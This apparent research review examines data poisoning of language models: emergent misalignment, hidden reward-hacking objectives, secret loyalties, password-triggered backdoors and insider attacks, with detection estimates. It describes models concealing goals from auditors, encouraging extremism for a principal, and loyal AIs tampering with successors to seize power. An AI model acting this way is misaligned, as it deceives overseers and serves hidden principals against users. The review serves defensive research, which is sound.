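The smaller dose, 500 million tokens, is about 1,200 times the 420,000 tokens that trained a model to output gibberish. It amounts to nearly 700,000 synthetic documents of average length. Writing them would be cheap, since the researchers paid about $500 for a billion tokens. Getting them into a corpus would be much harder, because an outsider would have to post on more than 500 million pages, by the estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

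Tice and colleagues did not look for the minimum amount of text needed to change a model's character, so these figures don't show that it takes this much. Misalignment rates usually came close to their final values early in mid-training, which the researchers take as a sign that much less text might be enough. But by their first measurement in that stage, the models had already trained on about 84 million synthetic tokens, 200 times the gibberish dose. The corpus was also about the same size in every experiment, so the results can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant. The researchers list this as an open question.

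### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without saying it is insecure. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48.

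*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the same code had no such effect when the training examples presented it as teaching material. The model seems to have responded to what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. An assistant who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious, while one who supplies it for a security course is not.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned, just as fine-tuning on bad code can. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI experiments with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from any one field made it broadly misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned too, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training. The researchers also made a reasoning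 model misaligned by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward gives the model no malicious text to imitate, so they took this as a sign that the misbehavior draws on something the model already represents.

Fine-tuning on narrow examples can also change a model's character without making it malicious. In a later experiment by Betley and others, models fine-tuned on archaic bird names began to act as if they were living in the nineteenth century, as *Story Imprinting* (2026) recounts. The researchers called such effects weird generalization. They also described inductive backdoors, which a model learns by generalizing from its training examples instead of memorizing a trigger and a response. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), even training on data unrelated in meaning to the misbehavior can cause emergent misalignment.

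### A few hundred examples

The effect requires fewer than 6,000 examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on parts of three of the OpenAI datasets. When the model trained on all 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A random 5% of the examples, about 295, gave a slightly higher rate. A single pass over about 59 examples had little effect, but repeated training on the 59 most influential ones recovered most of the full effect.

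The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the examples the researchers chose. The most influential examples differed from model to model, so an attacker couldn't reliably identify them by testing a model other than the target.

These runs contained only bad advice. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. With about 300 bad examples (5%), the model showed no misalignment on their tests, although its internal activity had begun to change. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The two teams used different models and graders, but the contrast suggests that good examples of the same kind counteract bad ones, as clean text on the same subject seems to do for planted facts. If so, the number of bad examples needed may not stay constant here either.

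Clean examples could also undo the change afterward. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and gave it 35 small updates, with four examples of secure code in each. Almost no misalignment remained. The same number of updates on correct health advice left a misalignment rate of 0.5%.

Good examples can fail to cancel bad ones when the bad behavior appears only after a trigger. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper responds to an insult by calmly giving subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The 5,900 harmless stories didn't contradict this behavior, because nobody in them insults the helper.

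The 100 stories contain less text than the poison in the gibberish attack, yet they changed the model's behavior on subjects they never mentioned, such as medicine and finance. But the result is fragile. Some of the harmful answers may have come from the model giving in to an unhappy user who had rejected its earlier, safer advice. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In that test, GPT-4.1 gave almost no unsafe recommendations after training on 100 harmful stories. After training on 2,000, it gave them at rates from 8.4% to 64.4%, depending on the question.

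### Selecting a character the model already knows

To predict text written by many kinds of people, a model has to learn how different characters talk and act. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), internal representations of character traits form during pretraining and persist through later training. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore select an existing character instead of building a new one. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so a model trained on examples of such code can easily predict them better by shifting toward the malicious character. The model then also takes on the rest of that character's behavior.

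A rough calculation shows why this could take so few examples. Suppose the model treats its training data as evidence about whether the assistant is malicious. Let $O_0$ be the initial odds that it is. Each bad example is $r$ times as likely from a malicious assistant as from a helpful one, and each good example is $s$ times as likely from a helpful assistant as from a malicious one. After $n$ bad and $m$ good examples, the odds $O$ are given by

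$$\ln O = \ln O_0 + n \ln r - m \ln s.$$

If the odds start at one in a million and each bad example raises them by 5%, about 280 bad examples make the two characters equally likely. If the odds start at one in a billion, it takes about 425. So a character that starts out a thousand times less likely needs only about 50% more examples. A character that the model can't represent at all has odds of zero, and no number of examples will select it.

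The last term is the effect of clean data. Unrelated text has $s = 1$ and doesn't change the odds, so the number of bad examples needed would stay constant as a web corpus grew. Examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations have $s$ above 1 and lower the odds. Post-training consists largely of such examples, which would make a character planted in pretraining hard to preserve. The calculation fits the results with mixed data, though its numbers are invented and training a neural network is not the same as updating odds.

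More direct evidence comes from the models' internal activity, which Wang and colleagues broke down into a large number of separate features using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. One feature was most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

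Nadaf blocked a related set of internal directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout fine-tuning on bad data. This reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more broad misalignment than keeping it to one, as one would expect if each subject adds independent evidence about the assistant's character.

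These results come from one model that had already been post-trained, so they don't show that the directions formed in pretraining. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, which makes it less surprising that the broad behavior disappeared. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code caused no more misaligned answers than the same code presented as educational.

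*Story Imprinting* gives a reason to doubt that models only select complete characters. In another experiment, helpful people in the stories began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people talked about crows. A model fine-tuned on both kinds of story mentioned bees in about 50% of the relevant conversations and crows in about 10%. The model more often adopted the habit of the character it resembled, but pretraining probably didn't contain a helpful character with this habit, so training can apparently attach an arbitrary response to a familiar character.

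Documents can also change what a later example implies about the assistant. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found that cheating on tasks during training made a model misbehave more generally. Documents that broke the link between such cheating and bad character removed the effect. An attacker might instead use pretraining text to create such a link, preparing a model for a later attack.

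### An erratic kind of villain

As with code flaws, the fine-tuning results are weak evidence about what pretraining poison could do. The models had already learned to act as an assistant, and the bad examples showed that assistant misbehaving or, in the stories, a character very like it. During pretraining, the assistant barely exists. *Story Imprinting* reports that a model that had not been through post-training took on the characters' habits much less when fine-tuned on stories mixed with pretraining-like text.

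The resulting character is also hard to control. Betley's model gave ordinary answers most of the time, and its misconduct was often blatant. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Obviously wrong advice also produced more absurd or satirical answers than subtly wrong advice did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that two models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. A model that recommends bank robbery to someone short of money would fail a developer's tests, and it would be useless to an attacker who wants it to help one company quietly.

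An attacker who relies on existing characters can choose only among those the model knows, and can't be sure which one the model will adopt from the examples. Bad car advice could come from a malicious, incompetent or sarcastic adviser. To get a character that is honest about everything except one subject, the attacker would need examples that rule out simpler malicious characters, and probably examples of good behavior on other subjects to keep the dishonesty confined to that one.

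### Familiar behaviors may take less poison

These results suggest that the amount of poison needed to install a behavior may depend on how much of it the model already represents, and not only on how complicated it is. General malice is much more complicated than downloading a script from one web address, but ordinary pretraining data contains many villains and not the attacker's address. About 295 examples were enough for broad misalignment, whereas even 2,500 documents rarely produced the harmful agent command. This comparison is inconclusive because the first result comes from fine-tuning and the second from pretraining.

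Attacks meant to make models comply with harmful requests also fit the hypothesis. The pretraining attack by Zhang and colleagues failed on models that could barely write coherent answers to such requests, while fine-tuning attacks worked on chat models that could already write them. Here too, the attacks took place at different stages of training.

*Alignment Pretraining* fits the hypothesis less well. The treacherous AI is among the most familiar characters on the web, yet training on hundreds of millions of tokens about it left a gap of only 6 to 10 points after post-training. This result is still consistent with the hypothesis if post-training, with its millions of examples of a helpful assistant, mostly selected a different character. In that case, existing concepts would make a behavior easy to install but wouldn't make it last.

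A direct test would plant two equally complicated characters in the same corpus at the same stage, one familiar from fiction and one invented for the experiment, and count the documents each needs. If the familiar character took far fewer, an attacker could use much less poison by choosing a behavior already familiar from fiction. If both took about the same number, fine-tuning would probably explain why emergent misalignment needs so few examples.

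## Hidden goals and loyalty to a secret principal

An attacker who wants a model to serve a particular beneficiary can't just pick a villain from fiction. Suppose a shipping company wants a popular assistant to favor it. A planted habit could make the assistant recommend the company whenever a user asks about freight, but a planted goal would have to shape many different actions. The assistant might soften a paragraph about the company's safety record or leave a rival's lower price out of a summary, even though no poisoned document contained either action. The assistant would also have to favor the company in conversations unlike those it trained on, and reveal nothing if a user asked whom it favors.

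The main experiments on hidden goals start from models that have already finished pretraining. They give some evidence that a model can learn something broader than a habit, but much less evidence about how many documents that takes.

### An objective taught in stages

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective to test whether auditors could find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters. If reward models have biases, a chatbot can exploit them to earn high scores with replies that users don't want. One bias in the experiment was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish.

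Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with the same documents. They first trained the model to predict documents describing 52 biases. They call this mid-training because it imitates additional pretraining, although Llama was already a finished chat model. For preference training, they collected several replies to each of many ordinary prompts, counted how many biases each reply exploited, and trained the model to prefer the replies that exploited the most. A final round of preference training taught the model to hide its objective when questioned.

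The researchers kept five biases out of the preference data to test whether the model had learned more than a list of habits. The model could learn about these five only from the documents, yet preference training made it exploit them more often, along with the biases it had practiced. The documents had taught the model what reward models rate highly, and preference training made it tend to act on that information, including parts that no example had demonstrated.

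When the researchers replaced preference training in the second stage with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies, the model exploited the practiced biases more but the five others less than it had after training on the documents alone. They suspect that their filtering left in some replies where the model missed a chance to exploit one of the five, and that fine-tuning on these taught it to do the same. Preference training is less sensitive to this problem because the model learns only from the difference between a good and a bad reply. The same documents can therefore lead to a general objective or to a set of separate habits, depending on the training that follows.

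It is less clear how general the objective became. The five biases were of the same type as the others, and the documents described all of them. In a harder test, the researchers put news articles into the conversation, one of which revealed a new preference. A model that aimed to please reward models should adopt this preference more readily if the article attributed it to a reward model than to, say, an academic reviewer. Llama showed only a small difference, within the margin of error. In the original model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

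The researchers also looked for a common mechanism inside the model. They found one feature that was active when the model exploited very different biases, such as inappropriate decimal places and unwanted film recommendations, and when it processed the training documents. But before the training, this feature had responded to chemistry terms and other technical text, so it is weak evidence that the model represents a single goal.

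Learning the objective did not teach the model to conceal it. Until the last stage, an automated questioner could get the model to explain that its odd replies came from the biases of reward models. After that stage, the model almost never did so. Concealment is difficult for an attacker who relies on documents, because a text that describes a hidden goal also teaches the model how to describe it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 14 hidden behaviors, models trained on documents about a behavior confessed to it more readily than models trained on demonstrations, even after further training against confessing.

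The replication doesn't include a model that went through preference training without first being trained on the documents. Such a model couldn't have known the five biases, so the documents were clearly necessary for that part of the result. But the experiment can't show whether they also reduced the amount of preference data needed, which an attacker would want to know. The researchers also didn't vary the number of documents.

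### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favor a real politician. The models were trained to encourage users toward extreme acts, such as sabotage or political violence, but only if the user already leaned that way and the act would help this one politician. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty. It is broader than a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, because the model has to judge what the user wants and who would benefit, but narrower than a full loyalty, because the researchers chose the type of harmful action in advance.

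The training data consisted of 60,237 synthetic conversations. In about 65% of them, the assistant acted on the loyalty. The rest were counterexamples in which it refused, either because the user's views were not extreme or because the beneficiary was a different politician. A language model that had not contributed to the training data wrote the test conversations. A judge model counted the loyalty as active if it appeared in any of the assistant's replies.

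| Model | Acted when it should have | Stayed off when the condition was absent | Stayed off for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no counterexamples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The loyalty appeared equally often in all three model sizes, although the largest has about 21 times as many parameters as the smallest. Hu and colleagues found that the rate of their agent command rose steeply with model size, but their models had to learn the command during pretraining.

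The model trained only on examples of loyal behavior, without counterexamples, learned to encourage extremism in connection with a certain kind of politician, not only when it served the chosen one. It misfired in just 5% of conversations where the user held no extreme views, but it gave encouragement in 39% of those where the user wanted extreme action against the chosen politician. Its errors involving other politicians were mostly about those with similar politics. It misfired in 9 of 17 conversations about one such figure and in none of 11 about a more distant one. The error rates for other politicians are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers checked 10 of these reported misfires by hand and found that the judge model was wrong about 3.

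An attacker who poisons pretraining would therefore need a source of contrasting examples, such as conversations in which an assistant turns down extremists who support other politicians. A web corpus is unlikely to contain many of these. Post-training does teach refusals, but they might weaken the loyalty as well as make it more selective.

Audits that only questioned the models found no clear sign of the loyalty unless the auditor already knew the politician's name, and even then they often missed it. Screening the training data worked better. A language model that rated random samples flagged poisoned conversations even when they made up 3.125% of the data.

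### Does complexity explain the large dataset?

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same fine-tuning method to give the 7-billion-parameter model a simple backdoor, in which one fixed sentence triggered a payload of one short, fixed reply. The backdoor's success rate jumped between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. The researchers write that the loyalty needed all of the roughly 60,000 conversations to reach about 70%, and they attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload.

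Supporting that conclusion would take results from a smaller dataset or success rates from partway through training, and they report neither. The success rate might have reached 70% after 5,000 conversations and stayed there, so the minimum could be far lower than the 60,237 they used.

The two behaviors also differ in more than their payloads. The simple backdoor responds to a fixed sentence, which is much easier to recognize than the political intentions that trigger the loyalty. About a third of the loyalty dataset consisted of counterexamples, which teach the model when to refuse but don't directly strengthen the loyalty. Installing the loyalty also meant overcoming a chat model's safety training, which didn't conflict with the simple backdoor's harmless reply. The loyalty was tested on conversations that differed from the training data in style and authorship, whereas the simple backdoor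 was tested on the same sentence used in training.

The gap in dataset size between the loyalty goal and the simple backdoor is much smaller if the backdoor must also be selective. Shortly after the simple backdoor reached full strength, the model gave the planted reply to 21% of inputs without the trigger. This rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. An attacker who wants a backdoor that works and stays hidden would therefore need thousands of examples even for a fixed sentence and reply. By that standard, the loyalty dataset was less than four times as large as the simple backdoor's, compared with 67 times as large if only the success rate counts.

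Earlier fine-tuning experiments suggest that neither the trigger nor the payload alone requires a very large number of examples. In some runs by Souly and colleagues, a hundred examples or fewer made a chat model comply with harmful requests after a fixed trigger, so a varied and harmful payload doesn't by itself take tens of thousands. The hidden tool call in *SilentCall* used a less conspicuous trigger, a date in the model's instructions, and took about 1,000 examples. The loyalty might have needed more because it combines a trigger that requires judgment with a payload that requires composition, but it's equally possible that the dataset was larger than necessary.

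*AuditBench* offers a rough check, because one of its 14 behaviors is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained this behavior into two versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version trained on 3,000 conversations designed to bring out the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 documents describing it. Both then trained on 1,000 further demonstrations while learning not to confess. In a test that scored how clearly the preference appeared in 50 conversations, both versions showed it more strongly than the unmodified model did.

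A lean toward one country's interests took about a tenth as many demonstrations as Lamerton and Roger used for their politician. The lean is easier to install, since tilting a policy discussion doesn't conflict with safety training the way encouraging violence does. The model was also more than twice as large as the largest Qwen model. The researchers always told it that it was the fictional assistant to which all the training data attributed the behavior. This instruction may have acted as a trigger that an attacker would have to supply in practice. The researchers did not look for the minimum number of demonstrations, so neither 3,000 nor 40,000 should be read as one.

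A better experiment would combine each type of trigger with each type of payload. Researchers could train one model to show the loyal behavior after a fixed sentence, and another to give a fixed reply whenever the user's intentions match the trigger condition. Repeating this with datasets of several sizes and the same proportion of counterexamples would show how much of the data is needed to teach the model to recognize the situation and how much to teach it how to respond.

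### More clean data and unfamiliar conversations

To test whether ordinary data dilutes the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned conversations mixed with real users' chats. Each model's training included about 48,000 poisoned conversations, counting repeats, but the amount of ordinary data roughly doubled from one model to the next. The table includes the original 7-billion-parameter model for comparison. The last column comes from a separate test in which an automated auditor improvised conversations with the model after being told both the politician and the condition.

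| Poisoned share of the data | Approximate training examples, counting repeats | Acted when it should have, standard test | Acted in improvised conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 65% | 81,000 | 69.5% | 10 of 20 |
| 12.5% | 384,000 | 61.5% | 0 of 20 |
| 6.25% | 768,000 | 64.5% | 3 of 20 |
| 3.125% | 1.5 million | 55.5% | 0 of 20 |

On the standard test, the three diluted models differ by no more than chance could explain. Increasing the total amount of data fourfold made little difference when the number of poisoned conversations stayed the same. This fits the idea that the effect depends on the number of poisoned conversations rather than their share of the data, although the number here was nearly 200 times as large as 250.

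The range is narrow, however. Even the most diluted dataset had one poisoned conversation in every 32 examples. In the gibberish experiments, models learned the behavior during pretraining even at the lowest poisoning rate, which was about 20,000 times lower. All three runs also used the same number of poisoned conversations, so they didn't test whether a tenth as many would have worked.

The loyalty looked weaker in the improvised conversations. The original model acted on it in half of them, while the three diluted models together did so in 3 of 60. Each model's rate is very uncertain because there were so few conversations. The unmodified models also sometimes gave similar encouragement without any loyalty training. The smallest did so in 70% of its conversations, so some of the original model's apparent loyalty may be ordinary willingness to go along with a user. Still, the gap is large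 enough to suggest that extra clean data left the loyalty almost intact in conversations like those in the poison but confined it to them. If so, the number of examples needed may stay constant for a loyalty that only has to work in a familiar type of conversation, but grow with the corpus for one that has to work anywhere.

The loyalty was weaker in unfamiliar settings, even in the undiluted models. In an earlier account of the work, Lamerton and Roger reported that the models acted on the loyalty in 85% to 93% of test conversations drawn from the same source as the training data. The rate was about 70% when a different language model wrote the conversations, and 40% to 50% when the automated auditor improvised them. They suggest that the models may be too small to generalize well, the synthetic data may not have been good enough, or the counterexamples may have made the models too cautious.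 The model trained without counterexamples acted on the loyalty in 14 of 20 improvised conversations, which fits the last explanation. An attacker may have to choose between a loyalty that rarely misfires and one that works in new situations.

In every successful case, the model encouraged an extreme act. The researchers did not test whether the models would also help the politician in other ways, such as slanting a summary of an election program or advising an opponent badly. Without such a test, a habit of encouraging extreme acts under certain conditions explains the results as well as a goal does. The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues provides better evidence of a goal, though a less sinister one, because the model applied its hidden objective to biases it had never practiced exploiting.

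### Pretraining text as preparation

Pretraining text may never produce a loyalty by itself, because a model can know how a loyal agent behaves without being one. According to an argument from February 2026, an attacker could still use pretraining to teach the model who the principal is, what the principal wants and how a discreet agent would help. A later attack on post-training would then need fewer examples, because each one could build on what the model already knew. The examples could also be less suspicious, because a conversation that hints at the priorities of a character the model already knows is harder to recognize as poison than one that states whom to serve and how.

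Some of this preparation requires no poisoning. In the discussion below *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a commenter points out that a model can play an agent of the Chinese Communist Party with only a prompt and no extra training, because it has already learned the party's aims and what an agent would do for it. The commenter expects the same behavior to be easy to plant, since human writing is full of people with hidden agendas, such as advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees. This is a version of the idea that familiar behaviors take less poisoned data to install.

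The post's author concedes that the model already has the knowledge but thinks instilling the disposition is the hard part. A model might learn from poisoned conversations to help users who say they support the party, yet show no loyalty when writing software for a military contractor. Imitating a famous figure when prompted is also easier than strategically pursuing someone's interests. Neither side of the exchange offers a measurement.

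If the principal is obscure, or the plan appears nowhere in public, the attacker would have to supply the knowledge. One possibility is to fill the pretraining corpus with stories about an invented agent who serves the principal, then use post-training to make the model adopt that character. Work on inductive backdoors suggests that the second step could be inconspicuous. The same commenter recounts that researchers fine-tuned a model on biographical details, such as the name of a dog, that were individually harmless but together fit Adolf Hitler. The model then answered as Hitler, but only when the prompt asked for a special format. It could infer the identity because it had already learned about Hitler in pretraining, whereas an attacker would have to add that knowledge for an invented agent. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that poison divided between stages in this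 way may look innocent at each of them.

Several results fit the argument without testing it directly. In the reward-model experiment, documents provided information that preference training turned into behavior. In the ship-dispatching experiments by Baines and colleagues, models without the documents followed the omitted rules less often. A model also retained the charter after contrary examples had changed its behavior, and this kind of attack depends on such retention. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that attacking two stages together was more effective than attacking either one alone, although both stages came after pretraining.

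Preparatory text might backfire on an attacker, as documents about badly behaved AI did when Tice and colleagues spread them throughout pretraining. The argument also assumes that planting knowledge takes less data than planting a backdoor, because it changes what the model knows and leaves its behavior alone. That assumption is doubtful, since Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each false fact, and the medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted with 2,000 articles had only a modest effect. Those false claims had to compete with true ones, whereas nothing on the web would contradict a story about an invented agent. The number of documents needed for such a story may therefore stay constant as the corpus grows, even if that number is large.

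The argument comes with two proposed tests. In one, researchers would pretrain one model with the preparatory text and another without it, then apply the same post-training attack to both with less and less poison. They would compare the smallest amount that works, how well the resulting behavior survives further training, and how often a screening model flags the poison. In the other, they would plant a detailed loyal character or plan during pretraining and try to activate it later with examples that look harmless. Neither test has published results yet. A positive result would show how much preparatory text an attacker needs only if the researchers also varied the amount of that text and the size of the corpus.

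The same preparation might also weaken safety monitors. Developers often build these by fine-tuning the base model they use for the chatbot, so knowledge planted in that model would reach both. This is speculative, and an attacker with access to the monitor's own training data may not need to plant anything in the base model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content.

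### A chatbot that consulted its owner's views

One released model favored a principal without any known attack. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behavior and said it was an unintended result of the model's knowledge of where it came from.

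If that explanation is right, no poisoned documents were involved. Ordinary training had taught the model who owned the company that built it and that this person had opinions on politics, and the model treated those opinions as relevant to its own answers. This makes it more plausible that a small intervention could turn existing knowledge about a principal into conduct. But looking up someone's opinion is much narrower than working for that person's interests across many tasks, and nothing in the account suggests that the model tried to hide what it was doing. The behavior also falls outside the definition of a secret loyalty in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which covers only models that someone has intentionally caused to serve a principal.

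The case also complicates measurement, because a model may defer to its own developer, or to that developer's owner, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. An experiment that plants such a loyalty would need an unpoisoned model with the same knowledge of its origins as a baseline. Otherwise the researchers would attribute some of the model's ordinary deference to the poison and underestimate how many documents are needed to install a real loyalty.

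## What an insider would need from a planted behavior

How much poison an attacker needs depends partly on how reliably the planted behavior has to work. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer might be satisfied with a model that drops its safeguards once in a thousand attempts, but an assistant that helps its secret principal at only one opportunity in a thousand would be almost worthless. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes three attacks that could end with someone seizing power. The attacker could be an employee of an AI company, a foreign state with skilled hackers, a misaligned AI system, or some combination of these.

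### Three aims

A model with an always-active loyalty needs no trigger. It pursues a hidden goal in all its work, such as advancing one person's interests and passing the loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. In Forethought's scenario, AI does nearly all of a company's AI research, and the loyal model tampers with the development of its successors until all of the company's most capable systems share the loyalty. Those systems eventually take power.

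A password-triggered loyalty stays inactive until the model reads a certain string, the password. An insider puts the password into the company's own systems, and copies of the model that have read it pass it to the copies they work with. Together, these copies tamper with the next model.

A password can also remove a model's safeguards, so that it obeys whatever instructions follow. Such a model has no hidden goal, so the insider has to supply one. In Forethought's scenario, the insider uses the model to plant a secret loyalty in a later model. Forethought finds this kind of password much less worrying than the two loyalties but possibly much harder to defend against. The password would be more dangerous if it also worked on the models that monitor other models.

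For these scenarios to work, the planted behavior would have to meet very different requirements:

| | Always-active loyalty | Password loyalty | Password that removes safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good judgment at a few important moments | A response from most copies that read the password, then sustained work toward the goal | Possibly a single success |
| Selectivity | Nothing suspicious in tests or ordinary use | Off whenever the password is absent | Off whenever the password is absent |
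| Survival | Until the model can influence its successor | Until the insider uses the password | Until the insider uses the password |
| Transfer to the next model | Essential | Essential | Unnecessary, because the insider directs the attack on the next model |

Only the password that removes safeguards has a close counterpart in the experiments. Researchers have made models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but so far only through fine-tuning.

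### One success in a thousand

If a behavior appears with probability $p$ in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At a hypothetical success rate of one in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 5,000 has a chance above 99%. That may be enough for an insider who needs one answer from a model without safeguards. However, real attempts are not fully independent. In the agent experiments, successes with the rare trigger were concentrated on certain prompts, so repeating the wrong prompt would have achieved little. A long project also needs a higher success rate than a single answer does. If it has 20 steps and the password has to work afresh at each one, an insider with a 90% success rate per step would complete only 12% of projects.

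An always-active loyalty is useless if the model acts on it only once in 1,000 opportunities. A model might get ten real opportunities to influence its successor, and at that rate it would have about a 1% chance of acting on even one. The loyalty also has to be passed on repeatedly. If it has a 90% chance of reaching each new model, it has a 59% chance of lasting five generations. If the chance of reaching each new model is 50%, the chance of lasting that long is 3%.

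Like an infectious disease, loyalty triggered by a password keeps spreading between copies of a model only if each converted copy converts more than one other on average. If each shows the password to five others, more than a fifth of them must respond. In the largest agent tested by Hu and colleagues, the ordinary trigger produced the planted command in about half of single attempts, which is above that threshold. The rare string, which is more like a password, worked in fewer than 2%. Sustained loyalty also requires much more of a model than producing one memorized command.

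Misfires add up in the same way, and a popular model has far more ordinary conversations than an attacker has attempts. Suppose a password behavior appears by mistake in one of every 1,000 conversations, which is again an invented figure. Ten million conversations would then produce 10,000 visible misfires, and an evaluator who ran 10,000 tests would expect to see ten. At one misfire per million conversations, the evaluator would probably see none in the same number of tests, but users would still encounter about ten across 10 million conversations.

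Existing measurements don't establish a misfire rate low enough for such wide use. Without the rare trigger, the agent command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts, which could still mean 6,000 stray commands in 10 million requests. Lamerton and Roger's politically loyal models misfired in about 2% of test conversations that lacked the condition for acting. Those conversations resembled the ones meant to activate the loyalty, so the rate in everyday use may be lower.

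A defender can discover an always-active loyalty even when it works as intended. If each act on the principal's behalf has a 1% chance of being noticed, the defender has a 63% chance of noticing at least one of 100 acts. A model that acts less often lowers this risk but also does less for its principal.

The behavior must also last until the attacker can use it. Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) gives the example of a loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run. Ordinary training in the last three months could remove it, so Banerjee argues that the attacker would also have to make the model resist correction. A behavior planted through poisoned pretraining text has to last even longer, through all of post-training and the updates that companies keep making after release.

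### What inside access changes

An outsider's main difficulty is getting text into the corpus at all. The 0.13% chance that a planted comment reaches the training data, which Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, combines three measurements. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of simulated poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is the product:

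$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

Of the roughly 190,000 pages an outsider would have to try to place 250 documents, only about 6,500 would have comments. Advertisements would not work instead, because the page content that crawlers save leaves out their text. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting rather than commenting on real sites, and they used only the filters behind Olmo 3's data, so the chance of success could be quite different at another company.

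A filter built to find poison would further raise the number of documents an attacker has to submit. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if such a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to submit 250,000 for 250 to get through, which is still only about 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. For a behavior that takes 500,000 documents, the main dose in the agent experiments, the attacker would have to submit 500 million.

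An insider with write access to the finished dataset can bypass both web collection and filtering. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less thoroughly, because most of it comes from private sources. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior engineers, who work directly with the data. Hackers who steal an employee's credentials could get much of the same access.

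For such an attacker, 250 documents is no natural limit. Synthetic text is cheap, as Tice and colleagues found, so an insider could afford hundreds of thousands of documents. Smallness still matters, mainly because a reviewer is less likely to notice a few documents than many. Suppose a reviewer, in practice a program, reads a random share $s$ of the corpus and recognizes a poisoned document with probability $r$. If the corpus contains $n$ poisoned documents, the probability of finding at least one is

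$$1-(1-rs)^n.$$

The table uses invented values. The reviewer reads 0.1% of the corpus and recognizes either every poisoned document or one in ten.

| Poisoned documents | Chance of finding one if the reviewer recognizes all | Chance if the reviewer recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 22% | 2% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 22% |
| 25,000 | Nearly 100% | 92% |

The odds of detection also depend on whether the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant as the corpus grows. If the corpus grows tenfold and the reviewer still reads the same number of documents, $s$ falls tenfold. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a reviewer who recognizes any they read, the chance of finding at least one drops from 92% to 22%. If the attacker needed ten times as many documents in the larger corpus, the chance would stay at 92%. A constant number therefore favors an insider at a company with a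 very large corpus, even if the number itself isn't small.

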